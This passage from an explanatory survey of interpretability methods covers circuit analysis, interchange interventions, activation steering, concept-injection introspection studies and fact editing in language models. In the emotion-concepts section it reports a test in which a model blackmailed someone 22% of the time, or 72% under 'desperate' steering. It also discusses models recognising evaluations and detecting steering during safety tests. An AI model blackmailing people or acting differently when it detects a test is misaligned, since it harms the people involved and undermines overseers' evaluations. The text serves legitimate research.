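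Three heads in the late layers had a strong positive direct effect on the answer. These "name movers" attend to a name and copy it. Four other heads affect where the name movers attend, and patching those four made the name movers attend more to "John". The four depend on heads active at the second "John", some of which attend to the first "John" and some to the word after it. Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, including two heads that make the right answer less likely.

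The researchers tested the circuit by replacing every other head's output with its average, and the model kept 87% of its logit difference. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. The two still behaved alike when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but a deliberate search found sets for which they differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect. The circuit also leaves out the feed-forward blocks, although the model failed at the task when the researchers removed every such block after the first layer.

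A successful prediction was better evidence of understanding. If the model discards the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without an extra sentence and 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

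Single-head effects in the same circuit can fail badly to add up. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured each head's effect in two ways, by restoring it in the altered run and by spoiling it in the clean run. Restoring one name mover raised the logit difference by 2.58, but spoiling it lowered the difference by only 0.29, much as in the toy model with a cap. The heads that detect the repetition had almost no effect when restored alone, which is closer to the threshold version. The gap between the two measurements, which the team calls an interaction effect, tends to grow with the difference between the texts. When only a noun's singular or plural form changed, the two measurements gave almost identical rankings of GPT-2 small's heads, with a correlation of 0.996. For the indirect-object task with unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51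 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

### Testing a hypothesis about variables

Patching can locate an important activation without showing what it represents. An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis about what the activation represents. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model adds three numbers by first adding the first two and storing the result at a certain place. The researcher runs the model on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copies the activation at that place from the first run into the second. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 9, because it adds the copied 3 to the 6. This is a demanding test because 9 isn't the right answer to either problem. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that are correct.

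The stored sum may lie along a direction instead of in particular neurons. With a known direction u, the researcher swaps only the part of the state along it, as Ferrando and colleagues set out:

h′ = h_target − (h_target · u) u + (h_source · u) u

In the toy model, with the negative review as target and the positive one as source, this turns (1, 1, −1) into (4, 1, 3).

Distributed alignment search uses training to find the direction, or several directions. It starts from a guess, repeatedly swaps activations along it, compares the model's answers with those expected under the hypothesis, and adjusts the direction by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed. Tigges and colleagues found their most effective sentiment direction this way.

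The training rewards any direction that produces the predicted answer, whether or not the model normally uses it. The risk of finding a direction the model doesn't normally use grows if the search can bend the space as well as rotate or stretch it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that Sutter and colleagues argued that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough non-linear search can match a network to any algorithm. Perfect accuracy would then be no evidence for the hypothesis.

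### When other components compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads took over the copying within the same run. The team called eight of these heads backup name movers and guessed that the model had learned this redundancy from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network.

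Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. To find backups without knowing them in advance, the team removed each head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranked heads by how much the effect of removing them grew. This identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead started by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the method was specifically detecting backups for the name movers.

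Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until something activates them. Ahmad and colleagues disagree. They asked four models whether statements were true, varied the dose on the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict, and measured how the contributions of later parts changed. Within the natural range, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γλ

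Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative, meaning that the part contributes more as the main signal weakens. Many of these parts already counteracted the verdict in the intact model, so removing the main signal reduced that opposition and, on this account, did not switch anything on. The line also predicted intermediate doses fairly well, though other smooth curves might have fitted too. Apart from a check on GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, the team studied only this one task.

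Results from the indirect-object heads partly support both descriptions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one backup head lowered the logit difference by 0.36 before the name movers were removed and raised it by 0.24 afterward, as the straight-line account would suggest. Another went from almost no effect (0.05) to 0.31, more like a dormant backup. Three others, which resemble name movers most closely, had about the same effect either way, so they were hardly backups. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured compensation in the larger GPT-2 XL after removing ten heads. Of the 0.97 logits of repair, 0.51 came from other components contributing more to the right answer, rather than from heads that normally suppress it. The straight-line account could also explain that increase, so the disagreement remains open.

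Removing one component at a time can make an important part look unimportant. Removing all of them at once can also mislead. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 3.68, while replacing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75. The heads outside the circuit help the model choose the right name when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit's outputs are replaced.

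Testing heads together can address this, but the number of combinations is enormous. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish* (2026) examined how well patching at one site can detect an interaction between two heads. In 171 of 185 cases, the mean squared difference between the competing hypotheses' predictions was more than ten times as large when both heads changed as when only one did. A researcher who suspects a particular connection between two heads can therefore learn much more by changing both together than by repeating single-head interventions.

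### States the network would never produce

Patching part of one state into another can create a mixture that no text would produce. In the toy model, the first and third numbers are both high for the positive review and both low for the negative one, but in the patched state (4, 1, −1) the first is high and the third is low. Grant and colleagues prove that this is hard to avoid. If a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They also found unnatural states in practice with sparse autoencoders, shifts along a difference of averages, and distributed alignment search.

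Swapping activations can create a state that no ordinary input produces. This is harmless if later layers ignore whatever is unusual about the state. But if the state activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, the model can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Suppose one number in a state is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but nothing later uses it. A second number is 0 for every review, but a later layer would make "great" more likely if it rose. A researcher takes the negative review's value along the diagonal between them, u = (0.71, 0.71), and replaces it with the positive review's. This changes the negative review's pair from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The model now answers "great", and the researcher wrongly concludes that the diagonal represents sentiment. The answer changed because the swap used a difference in the first number, which the model ignores,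 to raise the second number, which no review raises.

Makelov and colleagues constructed an illusion of this kind in 2023, and Wu and colleagues disputed how often it arises in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted extra pathways in four models with up to about 7 billion weights. The pathways did nothing on the test sentences, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them.

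Distributed alignment search readily found the planted pathways. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", 81–100% of its successes relied mainly on these pathways, provided the pathways drove neurons outside their usual range. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share varied from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Measuring how far an altered state lies from natural ones did not help separate false successes from genuine ones, because on the pronoun task the false ones tended to be closer to natural states.

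The two researchers' test restricts later neurons to the range they have in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. It separated false successes from genuine ones well (AUROC 0.82–1.00) when the pathway pushed neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, AUROC on the three larger models fell to 0.39–0.70. Changing the search itself may work better. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers cut the share of pronoun-task successes that relied on the planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell only slightly.

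In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended on out-of-range activity. This supports Wu and colleagues, but only for pathways the test can detect, and it detected at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that stayed in range. However, when Liu and Chen barred the search from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on the verb task looked suspicious. Nobody knows whether those were real illusions, because an unmodified model has no switch to turn the pathway off.

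### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even an intervention that avoids all these problems may not single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested this on networks small enough to search thoroughly. It found several circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation. Several algorithms also passed the interchange test with perfect accuracy, and the same algorithm could pass at several locations in the network. Larger models have far more possible circuits, so a perfect score on one of these tests is weak evidence that no rival explanation would do as well. The paper points to a stricter standard that requires an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

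Another difficulty is that a circuit may not be specific to the task it is named after. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each example of a task and compared them. When the units were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, mostly the same units recurred across examples, and removing them did more damage than removing a random set of equal size. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped heavily, because they consisted largely of the same feed-forward blocks. When the units were single neurons, the circuits were specific to their tasks but varied from example to example.

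## Steering a model while it runs

Patching changes an activation to find out what depends on it. Steering makes a similar change to get different behaviour. While the model runs, a hook adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at some layer:

h′ = h + a·v

Here h is the state, v is the steering vector, and a is a number that sets the strength. The weights stay the same, so the model returns to normal as soon as someone removes the hook.

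### Making and adding a vector

To make a model more flattering, for instance, researchers usually work through these steps:

1. Write two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as instructions to flatter the user and instructions to be blunt.
2. At one layer, subtract the average activation for the blunt set from the average for the flattering one, as for a difference-of-means probe. The result is v.
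3. Try adding v at several layers and keep the one that works best.
4. Try several strengths. A negative a pushes the model away from flattery.
5. Decide which tokens to change, for example only the last token of the prompt or every token of the reply.

In the toy model, five units of the sentiment direction u equal (3, 0, 4). Adding them to the negative review's state, (1, 1, −1), gives exactly the positive review's state, (4, 1, 3).

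The result is neat because the toy model has only two reviews and u came from the difference between them. In a real model, v also contains any other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as length or formality. The right strength also varies between inputs. In the toy model, for example, the positive review needed no change, and adding 5u to it gives (7, 1, 7), a state that neither review produces.

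Steering too strongly ruins the text, partly because of the rescaling before each block. Suppose the rescaling gives every state a length of 1. Without steering, the middle number of the negative review's state becomes 0.58. Adding 50u changes the state to (31, 1, 39), and rescaling then shrinks the middle number to 0.02. The next block receives almost nothing except sentiment. A real model needs the rest of its state to track grammar and subject, so strong steering makes its output repetitive, unrelated to the question or nonsensical.

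Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023. It can compute a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Nina Rimsky and colleagues soon followed with contrastive activation addition, which averages the vector over many pairs to cancel out more of the accidental differences between the prompts.

The best-known demonstration came in May 2024, when Anthropic briefly let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude". Its researchers had found a sparse autoencoder entry for the Golden Gate Bridge and held it at a high value, and the model worked the bridge into answers on almost any subject. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the method, called clamping. The software rewrites the state as dictionary entries, replaces one entry's strength z with a chosen value c, converts the entries back, and restores whatever the autoencoder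 had failed to reconstruct. The conversion back only multiplies and adds, so the whole procedure amounts to

h′ = h + (c − z)·d

where d is the entry's direction. If c is 10, a token where the entry already has strength 2 gets 8 units of d, and a token where it has strength 10 gets none.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Users can make a model talk about a bridge just by asking it to, so *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers used 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in the concept. A language model then gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for answering the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. The researchers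 tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one on half of the instructions and reported results on the other half. They also tested how well most of the methods detected a concept in a text.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (smaller model only) | 0.676 | – |
| Fine-tuning with small added matrices (LoRA) | 0.615 | – |
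| Vector trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder entry | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe's weights | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. This fits Yao, Li and Liu's distinction between a readout and a displacement. A probe's weights are a readout, and their training doesn't make them useful to add to a state.

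A reply that gets zero on even one of the three counts scores 0 overall, and every other reply scores at least 1. An average of 0.239 therefore means that at most 24% of the replies steered with a difference of averages earned points on all three counts, even though the researchers had chosen a strength for each concept. For prompting, the same calculation gives at most 89%.

Wu and colleagues also found that with every steering method, replies answered the instruction less well as the steering strength increased. At the earlier layers, even the score for including the concept eventually fell. They note that earlier studies also found that larger vectors harm a model's capabilities. *AxBench* measures this harm only through relevance and fluency, so a steered model could score well even if it had become worse at arithmetic or programming.

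Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the benchmark was unfair to sparse autoencoders because many of the entries had poor labels, a problem Wu and colleagues also acknowledge. They relabelled entries by comparing when each was active with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, and they chose a separate steering strength for each entry. The entries then steered nearly as well as LoRA, but still worse than prompting. Part of the improvement probably came from selection, because Jørgensen and Hansen discarded entries that had little effect on the output and then kept only the 50 best matches, whereas Wu and colleagues had to steer towards every concept on their list. Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions, which helps explain its better results but doesn't give developers a reason to choose a weaker method.

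### Persona vectors and steering that imitates a prompt

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to control character traits such as flattery. Given a description of a trait in ordinary language, their software writes five instructions that encourage the trait, five that discourage it, and 20 questions to ask with each instruction. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations under the two sets of instructions. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can subtract the vector to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced by accident, and can measure activations along it to monitor the trait.

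In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) studied prompting to learn why steering vectors are weaker than prompts. Like a steering vector, a prompt changes the model's activations during the reply, and researchers can measure this change directly. For example, they ask a model to be flattering, save its reply, and run the same reply through the model again without the request. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first shows what the request added at each token. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt changes the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while ordinary steering pushes equally hard at every token.

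They therefore let the strength depend on the state:

h′ = h + a · ReLU(w·h + b) · v

The term w·h + b works like a small probe that sets how strongly to steer the token. Training adjusts w, b and v to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. One version steers a single layer and another steers all of them.

The table gives their scores for how strongly replies showed a trait, averaged over evil, flattery and making things up. Stronger steering makes text less coherent, so they compared the methods at the coherence level that prompting achieved.

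| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Imitating a prompt, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Imitating a prompt, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The all-layer version also beat prompting on parts of *AxBench*, by 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger Gemma model and by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller one, although its answers on the smaller model were noticeably less relevant. Variable strength explains little of the success on the larger model, where a difference of averages scored 0.322. A single vector trained to imitate prompting scored 0.903 with the same strength at every token and 0.900 with variable strength. Steering all layers at constant strength raised the score to 1.053, so most of the improvement came from training the vectors and using more layers. Variable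 strength helped more with the persona traits.

Results were mixed for instructions about format. A single vector for "use a certain number of sections" can't specify whether the user wants two or three. Gemma-2-9B followed 71.9% of such instructions with the best steering method, 85.7% with prompting, and 93.1% with both. On Mistral-7B, combining the two raised the figure from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

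Imitation relies on examples in which prompting succeeded, so it is little help with behaviour that no prompt can produce. It could still help a developer who wants an effect that text in the conversation can't easily override, since a planted instruction can override a prompt.

Combining several vectors causes a further problem, because overlapping directions interfere with each other. In the two-number example of superposition, adding one unit of sport to any state lowers its music total by half a unit. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces vector addition with a single additional network, trained to edit activations to fit a written description. The description can contain several requirements at once, such as "Be concise and harmless". The network first moves the activation part of the way towards random noise, then rebuilds it to fit the description. On tests of persona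 traits, this method did better than the fixed-vector methods on all three models tried, but it takes much more effort to train than a difference of averages takes to compute.

Editing a model's internals can also change whether it refuses requests. This matters when developers release the weights, because they can't control what people do with their copies.

### Emotion concepts

Steering can also test whether an internal representation affects behaviour that nobody mentioned when building the vector. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that a model might have them because training pushes it to act as a character with human-like traits, and imitating parts of human psychology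 may be a natural way to do that.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the team found vectors for 171 emotions. In a test where the model had an opportunity to blackmail someone, it did so 22% of the time without steering. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it to zero. These large effects are good evidence that the vectors do more than change the tone of the text. But steering may push the model into a more extreme state than it normally reaches, so the results don't show how much the same representation contributed to the 22% of cases without steering.

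*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* found emotion vectors in nine small models from five families. Steering with them changed behaviour at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion weights. Such vectors are evidently not limited to very capable models, although their structure in these small models differs from what Anthropic found. None of this research shows that models feel anything.

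### Concept injection

Models often describe their own "thoughts", but these descriptions may only imitate how people talk. Researchers can use steering to check, by adding a known vector and comparing the model's report with what they added.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used this method, called concept injection, on nine Claude models in experiments first published in 2025. To make a vector for each of 50 random words, Lindsey recorded the model's state just before it responded to "Tell me about" that word and subtracted the average state for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added one of the vectors from just before the question through the reply.

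A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the report before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes replies in which the model writes "ocean" for no apparent reason and then infers from its own text that something is wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. The publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. To check whether the vectors simply made the model say "yes", Lindsey added them during unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no" and found no increase in wrong answers.

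The injected concept could appear in a reply even when the model denied detecting it. After an injection of "ocean", the model wrote "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the model lost track of the question, and with "vegetables" it wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". The explanation beforehand also affected the results. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept.

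In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. The visible text was the same both times, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier activations.

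### Replications on open models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

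The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. About three-quarters of Qwen's were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this view, the models answer correctly because of the steering itself, since a model steered towards bread tends to say "bread". Two further experiments support this. Mentioning the concept earlier in the conversation helped the models name it much more than it helped them detect an injection. When the researchers stopped steering before the reply began, Qwen named the concept far less often.

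They also asked questions that should always get a "no". At one of Qwen's best settings, the steered model said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, so a tendency to say "yes" can't account for the whole result at that layer. But at many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

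Smaller models are more prone to answering "yes" under injection, whatever the question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) proposes also asking the model, under the same injection, questions whose answer is clearly "no", such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. If the score for "yes" rises as much on these questions as on the question of whether the model detects an injection, the model hasn't detected anything.

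Prompts and training also have a large effect on how well models detect injections. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, gave a Qwen model with 32 billion weights a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Even without the document, the logit lens showed signs of detection in the middle layers, which the last layers weakened. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, before its post-training, reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo models, the ability to tell the difference appeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies, but not after training on good replies alone.

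### Whether this is introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that every injection also made the model's state unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting anything odd, whatever the cause. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported injected thoughts on these trials too. The models could answer only "injection" or "nothing", which partly excuses the mistake. But when the researchers added "manipulated text" as a third option, the models still couldn't reliably tell injections from manipulated text.

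Singh and colleagues also want evidence that the model represents facts about its own representations and does not merely react to them. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector exceeds some limit. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on the activations, but few people would call this introspection.

Studies of the mechanism show that the models do something more complicated than this program. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced detection in Gemma to parts that respond to many different injected vectors and suppress later parts that answer "no" by default. A single direction that favours "yes" cannot account for detection, because in 23.3% of the tested pairs of easily detected concepts, adding the difference between the two vectors triggered detection, and so did adding its opposite.

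In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller models a task that doesn't depend on a tendency to say "yes". They injected a vector at one of ten marked tokens, or nowhere, and the model had to give the token's label or answer "none". On average, the models picked the right token 44–66% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, and correctly answered "none" on 63–89% of trials without an injection. Some results were much worse. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama-3.1-8B answered "none" on only 13% of the trials without an injection. Zou and colleagues also tested only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so the scores are higher than they would be for randomly chosen concepts.

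Zou and colleagues patched attention heads and found one group that affects whether a model reports an injection, and one or two heads in a later layer that affect which token it names. When they redirected those later heads to a different token, the models most often named that token. The reports therefore come from identifiable parts of the network that track the injection.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how hard it is to find where a vector was injected. They injected a vector into one of nine sentences and trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the model's state just before its answer. The table gives the accuracy for OLMo 3 32B at different stages of training. Chance accuracy is 11.1%.

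| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

An injection leaves a trace that a simple classifier can find even in an untrained network, so a model may not need a general ability to inspect its internal computation to locate one. The model still has to learn to report the trace, and its accuracy depends heavily on the setting. When Rubin and colleagues injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

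The two sides disagree less about the results than about whether to call them introspection. Lindsey also required the model to represent the fact that it is in a particular state, and acknowledges having only indirect evidence that it does. Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as introspection if the model's report depends on the internal change, doesn't rely on the model's own output, and doesn't just put the injected concept into words. By that standard, some models can introspect in a narrow and unreliable way. No experiment has yet met the stricter standard set by Singh and colleagues.

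A model could meet either standard and still be unable to explain its own decisions usefully. A useful explanation has to identify the cause, and the large open models usually named the wrong concept when they detected an injection. The model would also have to explain ordinary computation, which lacks the conspicuous trace of an artificial vector. The findings matter more immediately for safety tests in which researchers steer a model, for example to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. The model may detect the steering and take it as another sign of a test.

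## Editing the weights

Unlike a steering vector, which works only while a hook adds it, an edit to the weights can be saved in the model file. Every copy of the edited file then computes differently on every later run, on ordinary software and at normal speed.

Some changes can take either form. In some models, each feed-forward block finishes by adding a fixed vector, called a bias, to its output. Increasing the bias by a·v has exactly the same effect as a hook that adds a·v at every token after that block. Ablation has a permanent version too. To stop a matrix W from writing along a direction u of length 1, an editor can replace it with

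W′ = W − u (uᵀW)

where uᵀ is u written as a row. Whatever the input, the output of W′ has no part along u.

Changing a single fact is harder, because the edit should affect one subject and leave everything else alone.

### Rank-one fact editing

The first well-known method treats a feed-forward block as a store of facts. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the block's first matrix detects patterns in the incoming state, and its second matrix, W, adds the associated information to the residual stream. The vector of neuron activations between the two matrices is the key, k, which W turns into a value, Wk.

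Suppose the key for "Eiffel Tower" produces a value that makes "Paris" likely, and an editor wants a value v that makes "Rome" likely. The smallest change to W that achieves this is

W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the difference between the desired value and the matrix's current output for k, and kᵀk is the squared length of k. The added matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of the same row, k.

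For example, let W be the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and let k = (1, 2) and v = (3, 2). Then v − Wk = (2, 0) and kᵀk = 5, so the edit adds a matrix with rows (0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0). The new matrix has rows (1.4, 0.8) and (0, 1).

| Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the edited key | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.4, 0) |

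The key (2, −1) is perpendicular to k, so its output stays the same. The key (1, 0) partly overlaps with k, so the edit unintentionally changes its output a little. For any key x, the output changes by (v − Wk) multiplied by (k·x)/(k·k). A rank-one edit therefore works like a steering vector whose strength depends on how much the current key resembles the edited one.

Meng, Bau and colleagues published this approach in 2022 as ROME, short for rank-one model editing. They chose a middle layer on the basis of their causal tracing, averaged the subject's key over several texts, and used gradient descent to find a value that made the new answer likely. Their formula also takes account of which keys are common:

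W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C is the average of xxᵀ over the keys x from a large sample of ordinary text. Suppose that in the small example the first entry of a key is typically twice as large as the second and the two vary independently around zero, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first row of the new matrix becomes (1.12, 0.94). The matrix still sends k to v, but the output for (1, 0) now changes by 0.12 instead of 0.4. The output for (0, 1) changes more, by 0.94 instead of 0.8, but this does less harm because ordinary keys are typically smaller in that direction.

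In 2023 the same group extended the method to thousands of facts at once. The newer version, MEMIT, solves for all the edits together and spreads them over several layers.

### How fact edits fail

A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such implications in 2023 with 5,000 edits and found that edited models often got them wrong. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the weight-editing methods they tried.

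One reason, suggested by the formula, is that the edit changes what the matrix returns for the key "Eiffel Tower", but a question such as "Which famous tower is in Paris?" produces a different key that may barely overlap with it. Shone and Dunlap also found that models recall facts through several paths, so an edit to one path can leave the old answer available through another.

Repeated edits interfere with one another. Suppose the editor makes a second edit with the plain formula to fix the side effect on (1, 0). The matrix, now with rows (1, 0.8) and (0, 1), sends (1, 0) to itself, but it sends the original key to (2.6, 2) instead of (3, 2), so the second edit has partly undone the first. Akshat Gupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that models edited many times in succession with ROME or MEMIT gradually forgot earlier edits and lost other abilities, then suddenly became useless.

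In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that the strength of a layer's causal tracing result for a given fact barely predicted how well editing that layer would change the fact. This was surprising because ROME's designers had used causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact, naturally assuming that this would also be the best place to change it.

Tracing measures which activations carry a fact in the unedited model. An edit only has to add a vector to the residual stream that outweighs the old answer by the end of the network, and blocks at many layers can do that. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact in the edited layer.

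### Small edits to a Qwen model

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths without gradient training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

The edit worked by stopping the model from repeating itself in its written reasoning. Before the edit, 93% of the model's attempts reached the length limit, usually because of these loops. Astra traced the loops to one direction that the feed-forward blocks in layers 15 and 19 add to the residual stream. It subtracted this direction from 64 columns of each block's output matrix, changing 131,072 weights in all, and the share of attempts that reached the limit fell to 33.1%.

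In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5. The budget in the table is the number of times the editing model could run Qwen on a batch of practice problems.

| Edit | Budget | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra: subtract one internal direction | 50 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude: change the output stage | 10 | 6.7% | 51.4% |
| Claude: change the output stage | 50 | 6.7% | 58.1% |
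| Control: only Claude's rescaling | – | 6.7% | 20.9–22.1% |

Claude changed the scores for the word "Wait" and for the marker that ends the written reasoning, and it shrank all the scores by altering the final rescaling. It did not change the internal direction. Shrinking the scores makes the choice of token more random. If one token leads another by 4 points, it gets 98% of the probability the two share. Halving the scores cuts the lead to 2 points and the share to 88%, so a loop that depends on the same choices every time is more likely to break. Shrinking the scores alone accounted for about a third of the improvement in maths and nearly all of a separate improvement in following instructions. Anyone running the model could get the same effect by changing a sampling setting.

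*A Bias in Disguise* (2026) used gradients to choose which weights to change, then trained only those. Changing 140 weights brought the score to 39.0%. When the researchers chose weights at random, 1,398 were too few, but 139,750 worked. The largest gradient-based selection, also 139,750 weights, shared only 58 with Astra's edit. Two random selections of those sizes from the model's 873 million weights would share about 21, so the two edits fix the same problem by changing almost entirely different weights.

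None of these edits seems to have taught the model any maths. Judging by the figures in *A Bias in Disguise*, the unedited model could already solve at least 3,500 of 7,498 similar practice problems with its written reasoning switched off and four attempts at each. Claude's edits to another small model, which rarely gets stuck in loops, didn't help. The 39.0% from changing 140 weights comes from a test that limited replies to 4,096 tokens instead of the original 32,768, so it can't be compared directly with Astra's 48.1%.

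The 0.016% figure is a poor measure of the size of the change. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) lists two rank-one edits to a single matrix in the same Qwen model, both meant to improve its maths. One subtracts a vector from a single column and alters 1,023 stored numbers, and the other alters 1,037,572, but both change the matrix's output along one direction, by an amount that depends on the input.

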